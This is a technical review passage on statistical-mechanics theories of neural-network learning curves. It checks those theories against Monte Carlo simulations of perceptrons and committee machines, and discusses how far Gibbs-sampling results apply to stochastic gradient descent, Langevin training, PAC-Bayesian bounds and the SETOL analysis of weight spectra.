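The first statistical-physics papers on learning curves included simulations. In 1990, Sompolinsky and colleagues combined calculations with numerical work on single-layer perceptrons. In 1991, Seung and colleagues simulated two perceptrons with discrete weights, one with a linear output and one with a yes/no output. At low temperature, their simulations agreed only qualitatively with the two simpler approximations.

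The critical loads for the ±1 perceptron with a sign output show roughly how large the low-temperature deviations should be. At zero temperature, the annealed approximation gives a critical load 16 per cent too high, and the high-temperature limit gives zero. An approximation can therefore be qualitatively right, predicting a jump to the right state, but place that jump far from the correct load.

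Seung and colleagues based their favourable 1992 verdict on a comparison with the replica theory, so it is only as reliable as that theory. Meir and Fontanari tested the theory directly, using Monte Carlo simulations to verify their replica results for single-layer networks with discrete weights. This check was useful at the time because nobody had yet proved the replica formula for learning problems.

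Low temperatures cause difficulties for the simulations as well as the approximations. Botelho and colleagues cite studies by Horner in which the time the ±1 perceptron needed to learn grew exponentially with N. Simulated annealing, which gradually lowers the temperature during a run, did not reach the global solution when the temperature fell linearly. A low-temperature simulation started from random weights therefore tests the theory of the metastable state. Determining whether the perfect student has the lower free energy requires a separate measurement, such as the integral above.

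At moderate temperature, the end of the metastable state is a good test because the predictions for it differ widely. In *Two approximations to learning from examples*, Diambra expands the replica free energy to second order in β. The table shows where the poor state of the ±1 perceptron disappears at T = 1. The annealed value comes from the formula in the section on the annealed approximation.

| Theory | Examples per weight |
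|---|---|
| High-temperature limit | 2.08 |
| Annealed approximation | 2.93 |
| Second order in β | 2.95 |
| Full replica theory | 2.95 |

If a simulated student stays trapped with 2.5 examples per weight, the result would therefore contradict only the high-temperature limit. It could not distinguish between the other theories, which agree to within 1 per cent. Diambra expects the second-order expansion to be adequate above T = 1, and its phase diagram shows anomalies at about T = 0.5.

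For continuous weights, *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* tests the theory more precisely. It simulates perceptrons that learn optimally from their examples, averages ε_g over many training sets and extrapolates the averages to 1/N = 0. The extrapolated error agrees very accurately with the theory. The variance of ε_g between training sets vanishes in the same limit, so ε_g is self-averaging, as the theory assumes. At finite N, the average error is smaller than the theoretical value.

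### The committee-machine simulations

Two groups of runs test the predictions for soft committee machines. Both used 50 inputs and temperatures near 1.

| | Biehl and colleagues | Oostwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | sigmoid | sigmoid and ReLU |
| Hidden units K | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| β | 0.8 | 1 |
| Steps before measuring | 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| Steps while measuring | 50,000 | 1000 |

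Biehl and colleagues recorded all the overlaps between student and teacher units at one load below the transition and one above it. For two hidden units the transition should come at a = 23.7. For four, the high-temperature free energy puts it at about 41. The same free energy predicts where the peaks of the histograms should lie:

| K | Scaled load a | Training examples | Predicted overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
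| 2 | 15 | 1875 | all 4 near 0.47 |
| 2 | 40 | 5000 | 2 near 0.83, 2 near 0.15 |
| 4 | 30 | 7500 | all 16 near 0.25 |
| 4 | 60 | 15,000 | 4 near 0.82, 12 near 0.06 |

The histograms agree qualitatively with the theory, showing specialization only at the higher loads. They also support site symmetry. With K = 4, each student unit should have one overlap of type R and three of type S, so the S overlaps should occur three times as often. Biehl and colleagues found very good agreement with this ratio.

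They conclude that the simulations confirm both the existence and the nature of the transitions. The histograms are better evidence for their existence than for their nature. The overlaps separate into two groups both for K = 2, where the transition should be continuous, and for K = 4, where it should be a jump. The histograms cover only one load on each side of a transition, so they cannot show whether the overlaps separate gradually or suddenly.

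Oostwal and colleagues came closer to testing the type of transition by measuring ε_g over a range of loads from two kinds of prepared initial state, with 20 independent runs per setting. The sigmoidal networks had a specialized and an unspecialized branch with clearly different errors, whereas the two branches of the ReLU networks had very similar errors. They consider this consistent with a discontinuous transition for sigmoidal units and a continuous one for ReLU.

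Their histograms for ReLU at 24 examples per weight, or 4800 examples in all, also show the two competing states. One has a few large positive overlaps, and the other has many negative ones. The second agrees with the reversed student of the previous section. For K = 4, reversing each teacher vector and adding half the sum of all four gives R = −0.5 and S = 0.5, so about a quarter of the overlaps should be negative. The ReLU runs thus support the theory's surprising prediction that a student can generalize well even when each of its units has a negative overlap with the matching teacher unit.

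The evidence for a jump in the sigmoidal networks is weaker, because 50 inputs are too few. At the predicted transition for K = 4, the free-energy barrier between the two states is only about 0.005 per input. With 50 inputs, the barrier makes the states in between only slightly less likely, by a factor of about 1.3, so it cannot trap a student. With 1000 inputs the factor would be about 150. Even without a barrier, a student moving at random would take some 20,000 steps to get from one state to the other if the steps are small enough that half are accepted, so a state that lasts for 10,000 steps near the transition does not prove that there is a local minimum. At much higher loads the barrier is larger, and the two branches there are better evidence of competing states.

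Neither group of runs measured a critical load precisely enough to test the predicted numbers. The test is also easier than it may seem, because the high-temperature expansion only requires βε to be small, where ε is the error on one example. Oostwal and colleagues describe β = 1 as a relatively low training temperature, but an unspecialized sigmoidal student has an average error of about 0.015, so the expansion should be off by only 1 or 2 per cent there. For ReLU the error is 0.091, and the replica calculation by Afanah and Rosenow gives a 9 per cent correction to the critical load. The agreement at β = 0.8 and β = 1 is therefore only weak evidence about training close to zero temperature.

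The runs did not approach the limit β → 0 either, because the number of examples grows as 1/β. At a = 60, K = 4 and β = 0.8, there are 15,000 examples and each step takes about 3 million multiplications. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the number of examples to 120,000.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When simulation and theory disagree, the first thing to check is the length of the run, because the other tests are misleading if the student is not in equilibrium. One way to check is to double the number of steps and compare runs started from random weights with runs started from the teacher's weights. If the gap between them shrinks with time, the runs were too short. If the gap persists, the simulation can be repeated at larger N. The trapping time should become much longer if a barrier is trapping the student, but only moderately longer if the student is moving slowly.

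The effect of finite N shows up when one repeats the simulation with, say, 50, 100 and 200 inputs at the same load and β, and plots the error against 1/N. For smooth learning curves the points should fall close to a straight line, whose value at 1/N = 0 is the number to compare with the theory. The continuous perceptron in the high-temperature limit shows what to expect. At finite N, students at an angle θ to the teacher have a probability proportional to

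sin^(N−2)(θ) · exp(−Naθ/π).

For large a the average error is then (1−1/N)/a, so with 50 inputs it is 2 per cent below the theoretical curve. The error of a single sampled student scatters by about 14 per cent around that average. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* found a deviation in the same direction for optimal learning. A run that starts from random weights and is too short usually gives too large an error, so the sign of the deviation helps distinguish this problem from a finite-size effect.

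A finite N also smooths out jumps in the learning curve. For the ±1 perceptron in the high-temperature limit, the probability of the poor state falls from 90 to 10 per cent over a range of about 0.3 in a when N = 50, and about 0.015 when N = 1000. A smooth curve measured at N = 50 is therefore compatible with a sharp jump in the theory.

To test for finite β, halve β and double the number of examples, which leaves a unchanged. If the high-temperature limit is the source of the disagreement, the discrepancy should roughly halve too. The annealed approximation predicts the following for the tail of the continuous perceptron's learning curve, where the high-temperature error is 1/a:

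| β | Examples per weight at a = 10 | Error above 1/a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 13% |

If theory and simulation still disagree after all these tests, that points to a failed assumption. One can test replica symmetry by training two students independently on the same examples, letting both reach equilibrium and recording their overlap q. If replica symmetry holds, the histogram of q has a single peak that narrows as N grows. If the students are committee machines, their hidden units may be in different orders, so one has to match the units before comparing the students.

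Checking site symmetry requires the whole table of overlaps between student and teacher units, because the averages R and S can hide a violation. Labeling the largest overlap of each student unit R and the others S makes noise look like specialization. With 50 inputs, the overlaps of an unspecialized student have a standard deviation of 0.14 or more, and the largest of four lies about one standard deviation above their mean. Plotting all the overlaps in one histogram, as Biehl and colleagues and Oostwal and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

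The assumption of Gaussian fields is the easiest to test, by repeating the run with inputs of ±1 instead of Gaussian inputs. The results should be the same for large N. If a difference persists as N grows, a few large weights dominate the weighted sums.

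## How far the results carry over to gradient training

Practitioners train networks by gradient descent rather than with a Metropolis sampler, so whether the calculated curves describe their networks depends on how closely gradient training approximates sampling from a Gibbs distribution. Adding the right kind of noise to gradient descent can make the approximation arbitrarily close. Ordinary training has a different kind of noise, and some results carry over to it much better than others.

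### Langevin dynamics and stochastic gradient descent

Langevin dynamics moves the weights down the gradient of the summed training error E and adds random kicks:

dw = −∇E dt + √(2T) dB,

where dB is independent Gaussian noise on every weight. One can see why this samples the Gibbs distribution by following the flow of probability through weight space. If p(w) is the density of students, the gradient causes a flow −p∇E. The noise spreads students from crowded regions into empty ones, which is a flow −T∇p. For p ∝ exp(−E/T), ∇p equals −p∇E/T, so the two flows cancel at every point and the density no longer changes.

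Stochastic gradient descent has noise too, although nobody adds it on purpose. Each step uses the gradient from a random batch of b examples, multiplied by the learning rate η, and this gradient scatters around that of the full training set. For small η, Huang and Deng approximate the process by

dw = −∇ε_t dt + √(η/b) Γ(w)^(1/2) dB,

where Γ(w) is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. If Γ were a constant c in every direction and at every w, this would be Langevin dynamics, and the weights would settle into exp(−ε_t/T′) with T′ = ηc/(2b). Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch would simply raise the temperature. In real networks, Γ varies with direction and with position.

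Near a minimum of the training error, the weights scatter along a direction with curvature h and noise strength c with variance ηc/(2bh), which adds ηc/(4b) to the training error. Under a Gibbs distribution with the training error as its energy, every direction would add the same amount. Huang and Deng report that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature in many networks with more weights than examples, though they warn that this can be a poor approximation. Where it is proportional, a direction with 100 times the curvature adds 100 times as much error, and the weights scatter equally far in all directions. The weights still follow a Gibbs distribution, but its energy is the squared distance from the minimum instead of the training error. The committee machine's tail of 1/(2a) assumes that every direction adds the same error, so it does not carry over.

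The noise in stochastic gradient descent depends on the student's weights, and this matters most when the student can fit every example. When its error on every example is zero, each example's squared-error gradient is also zero, so there is no noise. Stochastic gradient descent with a small, constant learning rate can therefore settle at such a solution. Langevin training at a fixed temperature T never does, because its noise keeps the training error above zero, so no fixed temperature corresponds to the learning rate in this case.

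When noise and gradient do not match, probability can keep circulating through weight space after the training error has levelled off, which physicists call a non-equilibrium steady state. Stochastic gradient descent also escapes from metastable states differently from a Langevin student, whose escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by T. Huang and Deng cite a calculation by Mori and colleagues for the squared error, in which the escape rate of stochastic gradient descent depends on the logarithm of the error at the barrier and varies as a power law with the learning rate. The trapping times calculated for Gibbs sampling therefore do not predict how long gradient training stays in a metastable state.

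### The plateau experiment of 1998

Ahr and colleagues looked for a weaker condition than a Gibbs distribution. If a training algorithm produces each weight setting with a probability that depends only on the setting's training error ε_t, all settings with the same ε_t are equally likely, as they are in the Gibbs distribution. The typical student with a given ε_t therefore has the same overlaps and the same ε_g in both cases.

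This suggests a test that does not require knowing the temperature. The replica theory gives ε_t and ε_g as functions of β, and plotting one against the other eliminates β. For the soft committee machine with sigmoidal units, the plot has two branches. Unspecialized students lie on a horizontal line at ε_g = 0.015, since their generalization error does not depend on temperature. Specialized students lie on a curve that starts at zero error. Close to the perfect student, the free energy gives

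ε_t = T/(2α) and ε_g = T/(2(α−1)),

so with five examples per weight ε_g = 1.25 ε_t, whatever T was.

The student had N = 150 inputs and K = 10 hidden units, and it trained on a fixed set of 7500 examples (α = 5). At every step the program drew one example at random from this set, moved the weights down the gradient of the error on that example and rescaled each weight vector to length √N. The training error ε_t and the generalization error ε_g both stayed almost constant for long stretches, sometimes at several levels in succession. Ahr and colleagues identified these plateaus with a heuristic criterion and plotted those for learning rates between 0.1 and 4 as points (ε_t, ε_g).

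At small learning rates, the points agree well with the calculated lines and tend to lie near one branch or the other. Some points lie between the branches, which the experimenters attribute to the small size of the network. At learning rates of about 2 and above, ε_g can be well above the prediction, and it rises sharply near 5, which is beyond the range of this plot.

At small learning rates, the overlap C between different student units shrinks as 1/K², where K is the number of hidden units, as the theory predicts. At large learning rates, however, C stays of order one regardless of K. Among students with the same training error, fast training is therefore more likely to produce those whose hidden units resemble each other, which violates the assumption that a student's probability depends only on its training error.

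Agreement on the horizontal branch is not a very demanding test, because any student that has learned only the linear part of the rule has an error near 0.015. The specialized branch is a better test, because there the theory has to correctly predict the relation between two changing errors. The theory also works for ten units, even though it assumes K → ∞.

The experiment could not provide a learning curve. Ahr and colleagues found no way to convert a learning rate into a temperature, because that requires knowing how often the algorithm produces plateaus at each training error. Two algorithms can share the same relation between training error ε_t and generalization error ε_g and still switch from one branch to the other at different training-set sizes. The calculated critical loads therefore apply only to Gibbs training, but the two kinds of state and their errors also appear in gradient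 training.

### Do trained networks obey thermodynamic relations?

A more recent test uses an image classifier and no teacher. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, studied networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals so that the length r of the weight vector has no effect on the output. The length still affects training, because a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Gradient noise makes the vector longer and weight decay, with strength λ, makes it shorter. If the noise is equally strong in all directions along the sphere of possible weight vectors, the length settles at

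r⁴ = ησ²(d−1)/(2λ),

where d is the number of weights and σ² the noise variance per direction. The direction of the vector then follows a Gibbs distribution with temperature √(ηλσ²/(2(d−1))).

With λ as the pressure and r²/2 as the volume, these formulas reproduce the ideal gas law. They also imply a Maxwell relation, a link between derivatives of the kind that holds for any gas in equilibrium. For the entropy S of the weights it reads

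∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln λ = (d−1)/2.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a narrow ResNet-18 network, with 43,692 weights, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Each run lasted a million steps, and they estimated S from the distances between 1000 weight vectors saved during training. After they smoothed the estimates, the two sides of the relation agreed to within about 3 per cent. The length r also followed the formula, except at large learning rates and strong weight decay.

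This is weaker evidence for a Gibbs distribution than it seems. S is the entropy of the direction plus (d−1) ln r. Since r grows as (η/λ)^(1/4), the second term alone contributes (d−1)/2 to the left side. The entropy of the direction contributes nothing if it depends only on the product ηλ, so the relation would hold for any distribution of directions with that property, even one that is not Gibbs.

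The noise in the real network was not equally strong in all directions, so the energy in its stationary distribution is an unknown function rather than the training error. For that reason, Sadrtdinov and colleagues could directly check only two of their four predictions. They also chose a narrow network, partly to keep it from fitting all its examples, because the gradient noise would die out at small learning rates if it did. The theory of learning curves assumes that the energy is the training error, and the experiment does not support this assumption.

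### Bounds from training errors at high temperature

Gibbs training also allows statements about real data without any teacher. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, start from a general theorem of the PAC-Bayesian type. It bounds a student's error on new inputs by its training error plus a term that grows with how much more probable training has made this student than it was before. For a Gibbs student without training errors, the logarithm of that ratio is −ln Z, which is the area A under the curve of the average training error E against β, from zero up to the final value. The same integral locates the jump of the ±1 perceptron in simulations. With P examples, the bound is

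ε_g ≤ 2[A + ln(2√P/δ)]/P,

and it holds with probability at least 1−δ. For 8000 examples, δ = 0.01 and an area of 400, it comes to 10 per cent.

A large network at low temperature can fit random labels as well as true ones, so its final training error does not indicate whether it has learned anything. The area under the training error curve does, because it stays small only if the error drops while the temperature is still high. This happens with true labels, whereas with random labels the error drops at a lower temperature.

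A bound of this kind can be much higher than the typical error. In the ±1 perceptron, when the number of examples per weight, α, is above 1.245, only the teacher fits all the examples and the typical error is zero. The area is then N ln 2, so for large N the bound is 2 ln 2/α, which is still 14 per cent at α = 10. But the bound requires no knowledge of the teacher or the input distribution, and it applies to the training set at hand instead of an average over training sets. It cannot predict how the error will fall with more data, because the area has to be measured again for every training set.

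Maurer and colleagues tested it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which estimates the gradient from small batches and adds Gaussian noise. The networks learned from 8000 examples to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 (MNIST) or animals from vehicles (CIFAR-10). The paper defines temperature for the mean training error, so its lowest temperature, β = 64,000, corresponds to β = 8, or T = 0.125, for the summed error E.

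| Data and network | Calibration factor | Bound | Test error, Langevin | Test error, ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 13.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 28.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
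| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 20.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

With random labels, the two-layer networks reached training errors of about 10 per cent or less, and the bound correctly stayed above 50 per cent. A fully connected network and VGG-16 behaved the same way on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The numbers in the table depend on an unproven calibration factor, so they are not rigorous bounds. A proof would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷, and the experiments used 0.005 to 0.01. To choose the factor, Maurer and colleagues also trained each network on random labels, where the true error is one half. They multiplied the area by the smallest factor for which the random-label bound was still correct, and used the same factor for the true labels. For LeNet-5 this reduces the area to a twelfth, so the low figure of 3.8 per cent depends almost entirely on the calibration.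 The factor varies little between repeated runs, but this doesn't show that it is correct, and the justification for it is a sketched argument for linear regression.

On the full ten-class MNIST task, the calibrated bounds are much looser. The bound is 25 per cent for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4 per cent, and 20 per cent for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8 per cent.

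The last two columns of the table also compare Gibbs-like training with ordinary training. For the convolutional networks, the test errors are nearly the same. For the fully connected networks, ordinary stochastic gradient descent gives test errors 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points lower. Even at T = 0.125, then, a network trained with Langevin dynamics can have a noticeably higher test error than the ordinarily trained network it is used to model. The bounds lie above the errors of ordinary training in all six cases, but no theorem guarantees this.

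### SETOL: the shortcuts applied to real layers

*SETOL* applies the annealed approximation and the high-temperature limit to the layers of trained networks to try to explain an empirical pattern in their weight matrices. For a layer with weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N often have a heavy tail that resembles a power law λ^(−κ). (The paper calls this exponent α, but it is unrelated to the load.) In large, well-trained networks, κ lies between 2 and 6 for 80 to 90 per cent of the layers, and lower values in this range tend to go with higher test accuracy.

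The derivation begins with the linear perceptron, where the two approximations give an error of 1−R and hence an accuracy of R. It then replaces the two weight vectors by matrices. The teacher is now the trained layer itself, and the students are random matrices that resemble it. The "quality" of the layer is the average overlap between them. Only some of the steps follow from statistical mechanics:

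| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The accuracy of a linear perceptron is its average overlap R | derived, for Gaussian inputs at high temperature |
| The students' eigenvalues have the same kind of distribution as the teacher's | assumed |
| Only the eigenvalues in the tail matter for generalization | assumed, then tested |
| The logarithms of the tail eigenvalues add up to zero | assumed, then tested |
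| The squared quality is a sum over the tail eigenvalues | derived from the steps above, for very wide layers |
| The formula for the eigenvalue distribution | chosen from several models |
| The exponent κ and the start of the tail | fitted to each layer |
| The quality of the network is the product of its layers' qualities | assumed for convenience |

The main evidence comes from a small network with three layers. As κ approaches 2 during training, the condition on the logarithms is met more closely, and accuracy begins to fall once κ drops below 2. The condition also holds approximately in many large pretrained networks. Because the condition does not involve κ, its agreement with κ being near 2 is a real finding. However, this is stronger evidence for a regularity in trained weights than for the derivation meant to explain it.

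The earlier sections show three weaknesses in the derivation. Overfitting cannot occur in the high-temperature limit, yet *SETOL* interprets κ below 2 as overfitting, based on the observed pattern and an analogy with other phases of learning. The paper also fixes the load, the number of examples per input, at one. At a fixed load, a student in the strict high-temperature limit learns nothing, so the paper's formula can only be an expansion at moderate temperature, where the neglected terms may matter. Finally, the trained layer serves as the teacher, so the calculation never uses the labels, and a layer that has learned the wrong thing gets a low quality only if this shows in its eigenvalues.

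The power laws are in dispute. *SETOL* cites one study that found none, and suggests that the study did not fit the exponent and the start of the tail together. But even a joint fit is delicate. In the paper's example, a layer of the image network VGG19, two starting points for the tail fit almost equally well and give different exponents.

The idea that early stopping acts like a higher temperature goes back to Martin and Mahoney, who in 2017 described a deep network by two parameters. One is a load, which noise in the data lowers, and the other is a temperature, which stopping the training early raises. In their account, a network that fits noisy labels too closely has moved into a phase of poor generalization, and changing the number of training steps can bring it back. They offered this only as a qualitative picture. Early stopping resembles a higher temperature in one respect, since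 both leave the weights poorly determined in directions where the training error is flat. But a network stopped early has not reached a stationary state, and its final weights depend on its initial ones.

### Data, teacher size and weight lengths

Even with perfect Gibbs training, the classical curves would not be exact for real tasks, because they also depend on assumptions about the data and the network. Some of these assumptions cause larger errors than others.

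Assuming independent Gaussian inputs is sometimes harmless. For a linear student with noisy labels and more examples than weights, the error on clean labels is (σ²+T)/(2(α−1)) however the inputs are correlated, because one can rescale the inputs until they are uncorrelated and change the weights to compensate. The correlations do affect the training time, because gradient descent learns each direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. If the variances differ by a factor of 1000, the slowest direction takes 1000 times as long as the fastest, and stopping before it is learned gives a different learning curve. With fewer examples than weights, the correlations also affect the final error.

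The size of the teacher is a more serious concern. Ahr and colleagues used a student with exactly as many hidden units as the teacher and labels without noise, so their experiment does not test whether the relation between ε_t and ε_g holds when the student cannot represent the rule. Replica symmetry also tends to fail in that case, so theory and training could both depart from the calculated lines. A real task also has no teacher whose overlaps one could measure, so only the two errors can be compared.

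Fixed weight lengths are realistic for networks with normalization layers, because the outputs of these networks don't depend on the lengths. The length still affects training through the temperature. In the formulas of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, the temperature grows as √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so stronger weight decay makes training noisier. In networks without normalization, the lengths do affect the output, and letting them vary can turn a gradual transition into an abrupt one, as Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found for ReLU units near zero temperature.

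The high-temperature limit also requires far more examples than weights, and many networks are trained on far fewer than that. The two-layer MNIST network of Maurer and colleagues has about 1.8 million weights and was trained on 8000 examples, or 0.0045 examples per weight. At the lowest temperature in the experiment, its scaled load βα is 0.036. In the committee-machine theory, ReLU units begin to specialize at 2π, which is more than 100 times as high. The comparison is rough, because the error measures differ and the network has a second hidden layer. The gap is probably so large because counting all the weights overstates how much there is to learn, since images of digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels would. Taken literally, the gap would mean that the network had learned only the linear part of its task.
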